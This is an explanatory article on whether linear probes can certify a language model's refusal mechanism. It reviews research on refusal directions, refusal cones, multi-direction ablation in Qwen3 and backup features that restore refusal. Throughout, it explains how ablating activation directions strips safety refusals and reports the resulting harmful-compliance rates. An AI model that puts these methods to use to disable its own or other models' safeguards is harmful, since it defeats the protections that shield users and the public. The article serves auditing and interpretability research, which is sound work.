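# Can a linear probe certify that a language model's refusal mechanism is intact?

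## What would an auditor mean by an intact refusal mechanism?

Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for malware or for help with fraud. Further training on new data, known as fine-tuning, changes the weights that produce this behaviour and can weaken or remove it. An auditor with access to a model's internals might therefore want a quick way to check that refusal still works after each change. One candidate is a *linear probe*, a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes while processing a request and predicts whether the model will refuse. Such probes often score very well, but what an auditor can conclude from a good score depends on what "intact" means.

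### The residual stream and directions in it

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. No layer replaces it; each one computes something and adds the result on. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, the layer performs two additions:

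$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from the current token and earlier ones, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The running vector is called the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer and token is an activation. Early layers influence later ones through this stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced one such route and found that the models write features into a small subspace of the stream, and later layers read them from there.

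A direction in the stream is a vector $\hat{r}$ of length one, and the dot product $\hat{r}^\top x$ measures how strongly an activation $x$ expresses it. To find a direction that has to do with refusal, researchers usually start from the *difference in means*. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations of each set at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract:

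$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages. Dividing by that length gives $\hat{r}$.

A linear probe also picks out a direction, but by training. It computes a score $s(x) = w^\top x + b$, and the training procedure chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss on $n$ examples with labels $y$ (1 for refused, 0 for accepted):

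$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[y_k \log \sigma(s(x_k)) + (1-y_k)\log\big(1-\sigma(s(x_k))\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses a typical method, training a separate probe of this kind at each layer with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The trained $w$ may not point in the same direction as $r$, because the difference in means depends only on the two averages, while the trained probe uses any combination of coordinates that helps separate the examples.

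One can score a probe by its accuracy at a fixed threshold, or by its *AUROC*, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three refused requests score 5, 3 and 1, and two accepted ones score 2 and 0. There are six pairs of one refused and one accepted request, and the refused request scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting ten from every score doesn't change it, but a threshold set beforehand at 1.5 would then flag nothing.

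So far the model has run undisturbed. Two further operations change the activations during the run. *Directional ablation* removes whatever part of an activation lies along $\hat{r}$, and *activation addition* adds a multiple of the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x \qquad\qquad x' = x + \alpha r$$

With $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, ablation gives $(0, 4)$. If a model stops refusing when we ablate a direction, its refusals depended on that direction. If it starts refusing harmless requests when we add the direction, the direction can produce refusal. A direction must pass both tests to count as a *refusal direction*.

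### The single-direction result of 2024

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made this approach standard with an experiment in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token after the user's instruction. This gave many candidate directions per model, from which they had to choose one.

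They chose among the candidates by their effect on refusal, not by classification accuracy. On 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, they ablated each candidate and, separately, added it. They measured the model's inclination to refuse as the log-odds that its first output token is one that typically opens a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They selected the candidate whose ablation most reduced refusal of harmful requests, subject to three conditions. Adding it had to push the average log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts above zero. Ablating it had to leave the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the gap between two probability distributions) below 0.1. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, which excludes directions that merely encode the opening words of a refusal.

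Ablating the chosen direction at all layers and token positions lowered refusal rates on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction at its original layer raised refusal rates on 100 harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation hardly changed the models' scores on most standard benchmarks. Scores dropped consistently only on TruthfulQA, whose questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes.

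The strength of the effect varied more than the paper's title suggests. On the validation prompts, the average log-odds of refusal after addition was 7.7 for Llama-3 8B but only 0.13, or roughly even odds, for Llama-3 70B. Arditi and colleagues also built the ablation into the weights and measured how often the edited models complied with 159 harmful requests. Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of them when given only the request, but with 4.4% when the request followed the model's default system prompt (standing instructions, here with explicit safety guidelines). The edited Qwen 7B complied with more than 70% either way. So in the Llama-2 models, something other than the ablated direction apparently still prevented most harmful answers, at least under the default prompt.

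*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* calls its result an "existence proof" and leaves open what the direction represents, which might be harm or danger rather than refusal itself. The paper's data could not have settled the question, because the filtered validation and test sets contained only harmful prompts that the model leaned towards refusing and harmless prompts that it leaned towards answering. The labels "harmful" and "refused" therefore applied to the same prompts.

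Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that control refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports directions that differ by category of refusal. The 2024 interventions still show how to test a direction, but an auditor can no longer safely assume that there is only one to test.

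### Why use a probe at all

The obvious way to audit refusal is to send the model harmful requests and read the replies. This is slow and unpleasant, and the replies can be hard to grade. Arditi and colleagues show one reply that opens with a refusal and then outlines how to break into a chemical facility, and another in which a model asked for a bomb tutorial doesn't refuse but gives a harmless recipe for what is more or less a bath bomb. A probe avoids the need to grade replies because it uses only the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts writing.

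A linear probe also needs little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations and the probe only takes a weighted sum of them. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that, in experiments it calls preliminary, a linear probe with 5,377 parameters beat much larger language models at detecting harmful prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that probes somewhat more elaborate than linear ones matched or beat language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. These findings informed the misuse monitoring of Google's Gemini models. However, those probes detect users seeking help with cyberattacks and don't measure whether Gemini would refuse.

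A probe takes little compute, which matters most when a model keeps changing, because an auditor would want to recheck the model after every round of fine-tuning. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction of three models through instruction fine-tuning and found that it drifted in all of them, with the largest shift early in training. The layer and token position at which one finds the direction can also move, according to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). The auditor can keep the old probe, which often still works on a fine-tuned model, though the review of earlier studies in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes exceptions. The auditor can also train a new probe, which will learn whatever separates the requests now.

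The first-token log-odds that Arditi and colleagues used for selection are an alternative that takes about as little compute as a probe. They also need no generated text, and unlike a probe, they measure the model's output. But they depend on a list of typical opening words, so a model that learns to decline in a new phrase will appear to have stopped declining. The argument for a probe is that it should not depend on phrasing, though that does not establish that it depends on refusal.

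### Three claims that one score can seem to support

"The refusal mechanism is intact" can mean at least three things:

1. The activations contain a signal that separates the requests the model should refuse from those it should answer.
2. The model's refusals depend on that signal.
3. Refusal works for every kind of request the audit covers, and so do its backups, the mechanisms that can still produce a refusal when another one fails.

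A probe score is direct evidence that a signal is present, provided the auditor computes it on prompts not used in training and compares it with a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the usual baselines. One is to train the same probe on shuffled labels. If it does nearly as well, it has memorised its examples. Belinkov notes that this control suits properties of single words better than properties of whole sentences. For refusal, a more useful baseline is a classifier that sees only the prompt's words and none of the model's internal activations, since harmful requests tend to use a different vocabulary. Even a well-controlled score covers only prompts like the ones tested. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalise to long ones.

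Whether refusals depend on the signal is a causal question, which a probe's accuracy cannot answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example that can be adapted to refusal. Let $Z$ be 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and suppose the last activation equals $Z$. The model gives "comply" a score of 0 and "refuse" a score of $Z - 2$, and always picks the higher. "Refuse" then scores −1 or −2, so the model complies with every request even though a probe on the activation has an AUROC of 1.

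Real models can come close to this. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models until they refused almost nothing. Probes trained before the fine-tuning still ranked harmful prompts well above benign ones.

The probe can also pick the wrong direction. Suppose two coordinates rise and fall together on all the auditor's prompts, but later layers use only one of them. A probe that puts all its weight on the unused coordinate scores exactly as well as a probe that uses the other, and only ablation will distinguish them. To show that refusal depends on a direction, the auditor therefore has to intervene and find that refusal falls when the direction is removed and rises when it is added, while the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. The audit protocol in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) first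 identifies which coordinates carry the refusal signal, then separately tests whether changing them changes what the model does.

The claim that the whole mechanism works covers every kind of request in the audit's scope, so it is false if the model now answers even one kind. By contrast, one good example is enough to show that a signal exists or that some direction matters. The auditor first has to write down which harms, languages and prompt formats are in scope, and whether the model has a system prompt (the Llama-2 figures above show how much a system prompt can matter). The auditor then tests the model's behaviour on each item, preferably comparing the results with those of a *reference model*, an earlier version whose refusal someone has already tested, because "intact" implies a comparison with a state in which the mechanism worked.

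A backup refusal mechanism, which acts only when the main one has failed, may leave no trace in ordinary replies, so a model can lose it and still pass every behavioural test. The auditor therefore has to disable the main mechanism and check whether the model still refuses. This test can still be wrong, because nobody can try every request, so the auditor would also have to bound the probability of error. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a testing rule that asserts a claim with a stated limit on the probability of asserting it falsely. Even a high probe score comes with no such limit for anything beyond the signal the probe measures.

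## Does refusal rest on one direction or on several independent ones?

A linear probe reads a single direction. If refusal also depended on a single direction, an auditor could use ablation to check whether the two are the same. Arditi and colleagues found one direction that controls refusal in their 2024 experiment, but this doesn't rule out others. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for more.

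### Searching for a direction by its effect

With a difference in means, the researcher finds out only afterwards whether the direction controls anything. Wollschläger and colleagues started from the other end. They wrote down what a refusal direction should do and used gradient descent to find a vector that does it. They asked for two properties:

- *Monotonic scaling*: the probability of refusal rises steadily with the multiple of the direction that one adds to the activations.
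- *Surgical ablation*: removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, and leaves its behaviour on harmless requests as it was.

The training loss for a direction $r$ turns these properties into three terms, each with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

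The ablation term is low when the model, with $r$ removed, gives high probability to a target answer to a harmful request. The addition term is low when the model, with $r$ added at one layer, gives high probability to a target refusal of a harmless request. The retain term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs on harmless requests with and without the ablation, so it penalises side effects. The model's weights stay frozen and only $r$ changes, starting from a random vector. The same model generated the target answers with its difference-in-means direction ablated, and the target refusals with that direction added.

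Wollschläger and colleagues tested the method on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A grading model scored the replies to JailbreakBench's harmful requests. For Gemma 2 2B, the rate of harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 79.9% when they ablated the optimised direction and to 78.6% when they ablated the difference in means. The rates after ablation were 80.3% and 79.7% for Llama 3 8B, and 53.5% and 53.1% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Ablating the optimised direction was therefore about as effective at removing refusal as ablating the difference in means, and it did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average.

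In a side experiment on Llama 3 8B, ablating directions trained with reasonably balanced weights on the ablation and addition terms made the model give harmful answers more than 80% of the time. Ablating a direction trained on the addition term alone did so only about 20% of the time. Adding a vector can evidently make a model refuse even when the model's refusals don't depend on that vector, so the usual test needs both its ablation and addition halves.

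### From one direction to a cone

The next step was to look for a whole region in which every direction has both properties. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a set of basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and considered all their non-negative combinations:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

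This is a *refusal cone*. With two basis vectors it is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is an octant of three-dimensional space. The coefficients can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction weakens refusal, so with mixed signs some terms would strengthen refusal while others weakened it.

Each training step draws random unit vectors from the cone, computes the three-part loss for them, and adds the same loss for the basis vectors. It then updates the basis and makes its vectors orthogonal again. The loss covers the basis vectors separately because they lie on the cone's edge, where performance tends to fail first.

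To test a finished cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it, ablated each one separately and measured how often the model then gave harmful answers. They report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the average obscures a decline among the weakest directions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the least effective sampled directions became markedly weaker as the dimension grew, and in Gemma 2 2B the lower end dropped sharply at five dimensions. The maximum dimension therefore depends on how weak a direction can be and still count.

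Within Qwen 2.5, the cones of the smaller models deteriorated faster with each added dimension. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream has more room for orthogonal directions that control refusal. The 14-billion-parameter model's residual stream uses 5,120 numbers per token, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's uses 1,536. Adding directions worked more reliably than ablating them, and most sampled directions could still induce refusal of harmless requests even in high-dimensional cones.

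Different directions within a cone also seem to work on somewhat different prompts. For Gemma 2 2B, the team sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. With few samples, this worked better than generating the same number of randomly varied replies under a single direction. The advantage faded with more samples, and cones of more than four dimensions brought no further gain.

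### Why orthogonal directions need not be independent

It is tempting to read a right angle as a sign of independence. If $r$ and $v$ are orthogonal, removing $v$ from an activation leaves its dot product with $r$ unchanged:

$$r^\top v = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; r^\top(x - v v^\top x) = r^\top x$$

But this holds only at the point where we remove $v$, because later layers compute new values from what is left. Suppose an activation is $(2, 0)$ and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving $(2, 2)$. If we remove the first coordinate before that layer, the result is $(0, 0)$, so the second coordinate is 0 instead of 2 even though the two directions are orthogonal.

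Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They optimised a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means, then tracked how strongly the activations on 128 harmful instructions expressed each of the two, layer by layer. Ablating either direction reduced the other's expression in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy it if, at every layer $l$ considered,

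$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when $\mu$ is ablated at every layer up to and including $l$. The cosine measures how closely an activation lines up with a direction, regardless of the activation's length. The condition is slightly odd because ablating one direction can change the cosine with another even when the activation's component along that other direction stays the same. For example, if $x = (3, 4)$, ablating the second coordinate raises the cosine with the first axis from 0.6 to 1, though the first coordinate stays 3. This effect is small if each direction accounts for only a small part of the activation.

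Training can't realistically make these cosines exactly equal, so the search adds a penalty on their squared differences over the first 90% of the layers. Results varied a lot between runs, so the team trained five candidates for each new direction and kept the one that left the least refusal on validation prompts.

Even so, they found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of one another, and each raised the rate of harmful answers much more than a random vector did. Later directions tended to be weaker, possibly because the model has only a few such directions or because each added constraint makes the search harder.

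Wollschläger and colleagues then ablated several independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The rate of harmful answers rose with each added direction. With four or more, it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference in means, though the gains shrank after the fourth. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such improvement. They conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

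These directions are constructed so that ablating one hardly changes how strongly the model's activations on harmful prompts project onto the difference in means. A probe along the difference in means should therefore give nearly its usual scores while the ablated model refuses far less often.

### What the dimension of a cone counts

A cone of four dimensions can come from a single mechanism rather than four. Suppose a model refuses whenever $x_1 + x_2 > 3$, and its activation is $(2, 2)$ on harmful requests and $(0, 0)$ on harmless ones. Ablating the first coordinate on a harmful request gives $(0, 2)$, so the sum drops to 2 and the model complies. Ablating the second coordinate instead has the same effect. Adding 4 to either coordinate on a harmless request makes the model refuse.

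Every direction in between, $r = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ with $\theta$ between 0° and 90°, also works. On a harmful request, the sum after ablating $r$ is $2 - 2\sin 2\theta$, which is never above 2. On a harmless request, the sum after adding $4r$ is $4(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$, which is never below 4. So the model has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though its refusal mechanism only compares one sum with one threshold.

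The example extends to $N$ coordinates, each equal to 2 on harmful requests. Ablating a basis vector then removes only $1/N$ of the sum, so it stops refusal only if the threshold lies between $2(N-1)$ and $2N$. The basis vectors are the weakest directions in the cone, and they get weaker as $N$ grows, much as in the measured cones. The coordinates don't influence one another, so they would pass as representationally independent, apart from the small effect on the cosine. If harmful prompts differ in how far they exceed the threshold, the model refuses fewer of them as more coordinates are ablated, as in Gemma 2 2B. These experiments therefore fit one mechanism with several inputs about as well as they fit several mechanisms, though the example doesn't prove that real models refuse by summing and thresholding.

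Backup mechanisms would respond differently to ablation. Suppose the model refuses if $x_1 > 1$ *or* $x_2 > 1$. With an activation of $(2, 2)$, the model still refuses if we ablate one coordinate, and stops only if we ablate both. Two directions that each stop most refusals when removed alone can't be backing each other up on those prompts. The cones are therefore good evidence that many directions control refusal, but weak evidence for redundancy.

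Optimisation also finds directions that can control refusal, which may differ from those that normally determine whether the model refuses. Ablating a direction has an effect only if the activations have some component along it, but that component could be much the same for harmful and harmless requests. The retain term excludes directions whose removal disturbs ordinary answers, and the addition term requires that adding the direction can trigger a refusal. Neither term requires that harmful requests alone change the component along the direction.

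Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss fully distinct mechanisms, because all their directions share the same training targets. They also acknowledge that they can't rule out undiscovered regions of activation space that control refusal. The second limit matters more in an audit, because it applies no matter how many directions the auditor has already found.

### What safety training adds to a model

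Starting from the changes that training makes avoids part of this difficulty. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised as, for example, a role-play or a hypothetical story. The training lowered the average harmfulness score of the replies from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a linear map to the change in activations and used singular value decomposition to split that map into orthogonal components, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for.

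To count the components that matter, they used the *effective rank*, the smallest number that together explain a chosen share $\tau$ of the shift. With singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, it is

$$k = \min\Big\{r : \frac{\sum_{i \le r}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2} \ge \tau\Big\}$$

After supervised fine-tuning on example refusals, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the last layer. After preference training, which teaches the model to favour one reply over another, the effective rank kept rising through the last layer. It therefore depended on the layer and the training method, even when the starting model and safety goal were the same.

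When Pan and colleagues removed the dominant direction of layer 25, the fine-tuned model lost its ability to refuse altogether. The smaller components had narrower effects. At layer 14, the second component responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and slightly reduced activation along the dominant direction of layer 25. The fifth responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and slightly increased that activation. The sixth responded to one style of jailbreak that combines an imaginary scene with a demand for a cheerful opening line. Without it, the model no longer refused jailbreaks of that style but still handled the other attacks.

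That last result fits neither a single direction nor a set of equals. A model can have one direction on which refusal as a whole depends and others that matter only for certain prompts. (Whether the subject of a request also has its own direction is a separate matter, on which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* offers evidence.)

Pan and colleagues also compared their components with an ordinary probe direction. In the early layers, the probe predicted refusal better than the dominant component did. But the best of the first hundred components came close to the probe's accuracy, although all hundred were nearly orthogonal to the probe direction. Pan and colleagues infer that the probe direction combines several safety features. If they are right, a small contributor like the sixth component could disappear without changing the probe's accuracy much.

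Pan and colleagues point out that the method captures only what fine-tuning changed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could already recognise toxic content and refuse plain harmful requests, and any feature that needed no adjustment would not appear among the components. The results describe how this model learned to refuse disguised requests, and the refusals it had already learned may be organised differently.

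### Models in which one direction is no longer enough

In the models that Wollschläger and colleagues studied, removing one well-chosen direction usually broke refusal, but some newer models still refuse afterward. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) ran ablations on four sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The tests used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and counted a reply only if the model agreed to help and supplied harmful information.

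Besides the difference in means, Winninger used three methods that give several directions. The first is the cone optimisation described above. The second sorts harmful prompts into clusters by topic and combines the clusters' differences in means. The third, RFM, fits a non-linear classifier to activations on harmful and harmless requests and takes the directions along which its output changes fastest. The table shows the share of requests that received harmful help.

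| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | RFM, 1 direction | RFM, 3 directions | RFM, 5 directions | Clusters, 5 directions | Cone optimisation, 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.12 | not run |

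In the 8B model, ablating one direction has little effect on refusal, but ablating five has a large effect. The disruption caused by ablation doesn't explain this on its own, since ablating up to ten random directions didn't change the refusal rates of the 8B and 14B models. The smallest model is less clear-cut, because random ablations raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.22 to 0.45. The method used to find the directions also matters. In the 8B model, five directions gave 0.73 with RFM but only 0.37 with clusters and 0.34 with cone optimisation, so a failed ablation may be due to poorly chosen directions as much as to a robust model.

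The 14B model is the hardest to interpret. Five directions made it comply with at most 19% of the requests, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped for reasons Winninger could not explain. Its refusals may rest on more directions, on something that no small set of directions captures, or on directions the method did not find.

The extra directions in the 8B model also don't behave like independent refusal directions. When Winninger removed only those and left the first direction in place, the effect shrank considerably. Winninger also added each direction to activations on harmless requests. The first induced refusal, the second did so for some sentences but soon produced nonsense, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none. A refusal direction should suppress refusal when removed and induce it when added, and only the first clearly does both. The later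 directions don't qualify as backups either, because a true backup should be able to produce a refusal by itself. Winninger leaves open whether the mismatch comes from an implementation error or a wrong picture of the geometry.

Model size can't fully explain why some models spread refusal over more directions than others. Wollschläger and colleagues raised the rate of harmful answers in Qwen 2.5 14B from 4.9% to 76.2% by ablating the difference in means alone. The Qwen3 model that hardly changed is one generation newer and has the same nominal size, although the two studies used different test sets and graders. *Refusal Structure Across Models* finds that smaller Llama models rely less on a single direction. One direction was enough for about 80% compliance in Llama 3.1 8B, but for only about 21% and 15% in the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. These figures come from an informal personal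 project and deserve less weight than the others.

Training data may account for some of the differences. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a model with one billion parameters, OLMo 2 1B, and started from the observation that training refusals tend to open with the same few words. For the first token of a refusal, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the last activation is

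$$g_i = W p_i - w_{r_i}$$

where $w_{r_i}$ is the output vector of the token that opens refusal $i$, and $W p_i$ is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal opens with the same token, all these gradients share the term $-w_r$, and training tends to push the activations on all harmful prompts the same way.

Labunets measures the concentration by the *stable rank*, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the matrix of target opening tokens, this equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. If all refusals open with the same token, the stable rank is 1. If four opening tokens are equally common, it is 4, and if one accounts for 80% of the refusals, it is 1.25. In controlled fine-tuning, more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks in the gradients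 and activations, and ablating a single direction then removed less of the refusal behaviour.

This case study covers only one small model, but it suggests that the apparent number of refusal directions may depend partly on how a developer worded the training refusals. If so, an auditor would have no reason to assume that a count from one model holds for another model, or for the same model after a round of safety training.

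### Features that stay silent until others fail

Direct evidence for backups comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), in which Prakash, Yeo and colleagues studied refusal at the level of individual features. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for sets of features whose removal turned a refusal into compliance, then pruned those sets. Across 861 harmful prompts, this left 2,538 critical features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Removing them made Gemma comply with 33% of the prompts and Llama with 70%.

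Most of these critical features were inactive on the prompts for which they were critical (1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama). When Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the ablation, it succeeded on fewer prompts, down from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. This is surprising because setting an inactive feature to zero should change nothing. They offer the explanation that removing the active features lets the inactive ones switch on downstream and restore the refusal, which they call a hydra effect.

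In Llama, 74% of the silent features became active on tokens that belong to the chat format, almost always the marker at the beginning of the text. In Gemma, they became active on a wider range of tokens. Turning the features up by hand made Gemma warn that meditation was dangerous and, at higher strength, refuse to discuss it. The same treatment made Llama produce only an occasional stray "no". Gemma's silent features can therefore produce refusal by themselves, as one would expect of a backup, but the evidence that Llama's serve as a backup is weaker.

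As a control, Prakash and colleagues removed the same number of random active features. Llama then complied with none of the prompts and Gemma with five. This rules out the explanation that any disturbance of that size breaks refusal, but it doesn't show whether a random disturbance also activates the silent features. The dictionary itself is another concern, because many of the critical features appeared to be about punctuation or programming, and autoencoders trained from different random starts share only about 30% of their features. Some apparent replacements of one feature by another may be the autoencoder relabeling information that was already present.

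In a small test in the same study, Prakash and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama's feature activations and removed the features to which it gave the largest weights. Llama then complied on only 101 prompts, far fewer than when the researchers chose features with a model that also accounts for interactions between pairs of features. Silent features are a particular problem for a linear probe because it can't learn from a feature that never varies in its training data.

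Other recent work also describes refusal as redundant, though not always in the same sense. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that, in four models, 28% to 48% of the components upstream of the intervention reproduced 88% to 101% of the full steering effect. The remaining components were redundant in that steering did not need them, but this does not establish whether they would take over if the others failed. In some models, steering the remaining components alone still had a weak effect.

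*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to select the 1% of the model's weights most important for refusal. The two selections overlapped by only 3% to 6%, compared with 0.5% for a random choice, yet editing either set was enough to install refusal. Many different parts of a network can evidently carry the behaviour, but this doesn't mean that a given model has several working at once. The experiment by Prakash and colleagues is closer to what an auditor needs, because they disabled one part and observed whether another took over. It also makes any single ablation harder to interpret, since a direction that matters in normal operation can appear unimportant if a backup takes over when it is removed.

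## Do different kinds of request use different refusal directions?

Most of the experiments so far pooled all harmful requests and looked for directions that control refusal of the whole pool. But models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm. A model may refuse to write malware because malware is harmful, but decline to transcribe a recording because it can't process audio, or decline to answer a question because details are missing. If each kind of refusal had its own direction, a probe for one kind could score perfectly on a model that had stopped refusing for the other reasons.

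### Eleven sets of prompts

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues looked for such differences in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B with 11 sets of prompts from four public datasets:

- Six sets concern safety or content policy. Two of them contain general harmful requests, from the datasets WildGuardMix and CoCoNot. The other four come from SorryBench and cover hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give.
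- Four sets from CoCoNot contain requests that the model can't fulfil as they stand. The prompts treat the model as a person, require abilities it lacks, leave out information or are too ambiguous to answer. "Unanswerable requests" is a convenient name for all four.
- One set comes from XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that look similar.

For each set, the team computed a difference in means from 32 of these prompts and 32 benign ones, using activations at a template token after the user's request. All the sets except XSTest shared one pool of benign prompts from WildGuardMix.

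In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and Joad and colleagues conclude that different categories have geometrically distinct directions. The full list of cosines shows that the directions for the six safety sets are, on average, more similar to each other (0.51 to 0.92, average 0.77) than to the directions for unanswerable requests (average 0.47). The XSTest direction is almost at right angles to the one for incomplete requests (−0.06).

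Sampling error explains little of this. When the team recomputed the direction for one category from different samples of 32 prompts, the cosine between the results was 0.97 or higher. (The smallest sets contain only about 50 prompts, so their samples overlapped heavily.)

Using the same benign prompts for every category creates some overlap by itself, so two categories' refusal directions can have a cosine of 0.5 even if the categories have nothing in common except that both differ from the benign prompts. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the average activations on the two categories and $m_0$ the average on the benign prompts. If the three averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the directions $m_A - m_0$ and $m_B - m_0$ meet at 60° and have a cosine of 0.5.

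The source of the prompts probably matters too. Because the benign prompts come from WildGuardMix, the CoCoNot directions also contain any difference in style between the two datasets. This may be why CoCoNot's safety set has cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with CoCoNot's unanswerable requests, compared with only 0.13 to 0.31 for the WildGuardMix safety set. But the dataset can't be the main influence, since CoCoNot's safety set is even closer to the four SorryBench sets (0.81 to 0.89).

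### Adding any of the directions makes a model refuse

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations and measured refusals on 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half benign. They had chosen the prompts so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of each group. Strongly adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both groups. Most directions worked about as well in Llama and Qwen. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised Llama's refusals only to about 65–70% and left Qwen's near the original 50%.

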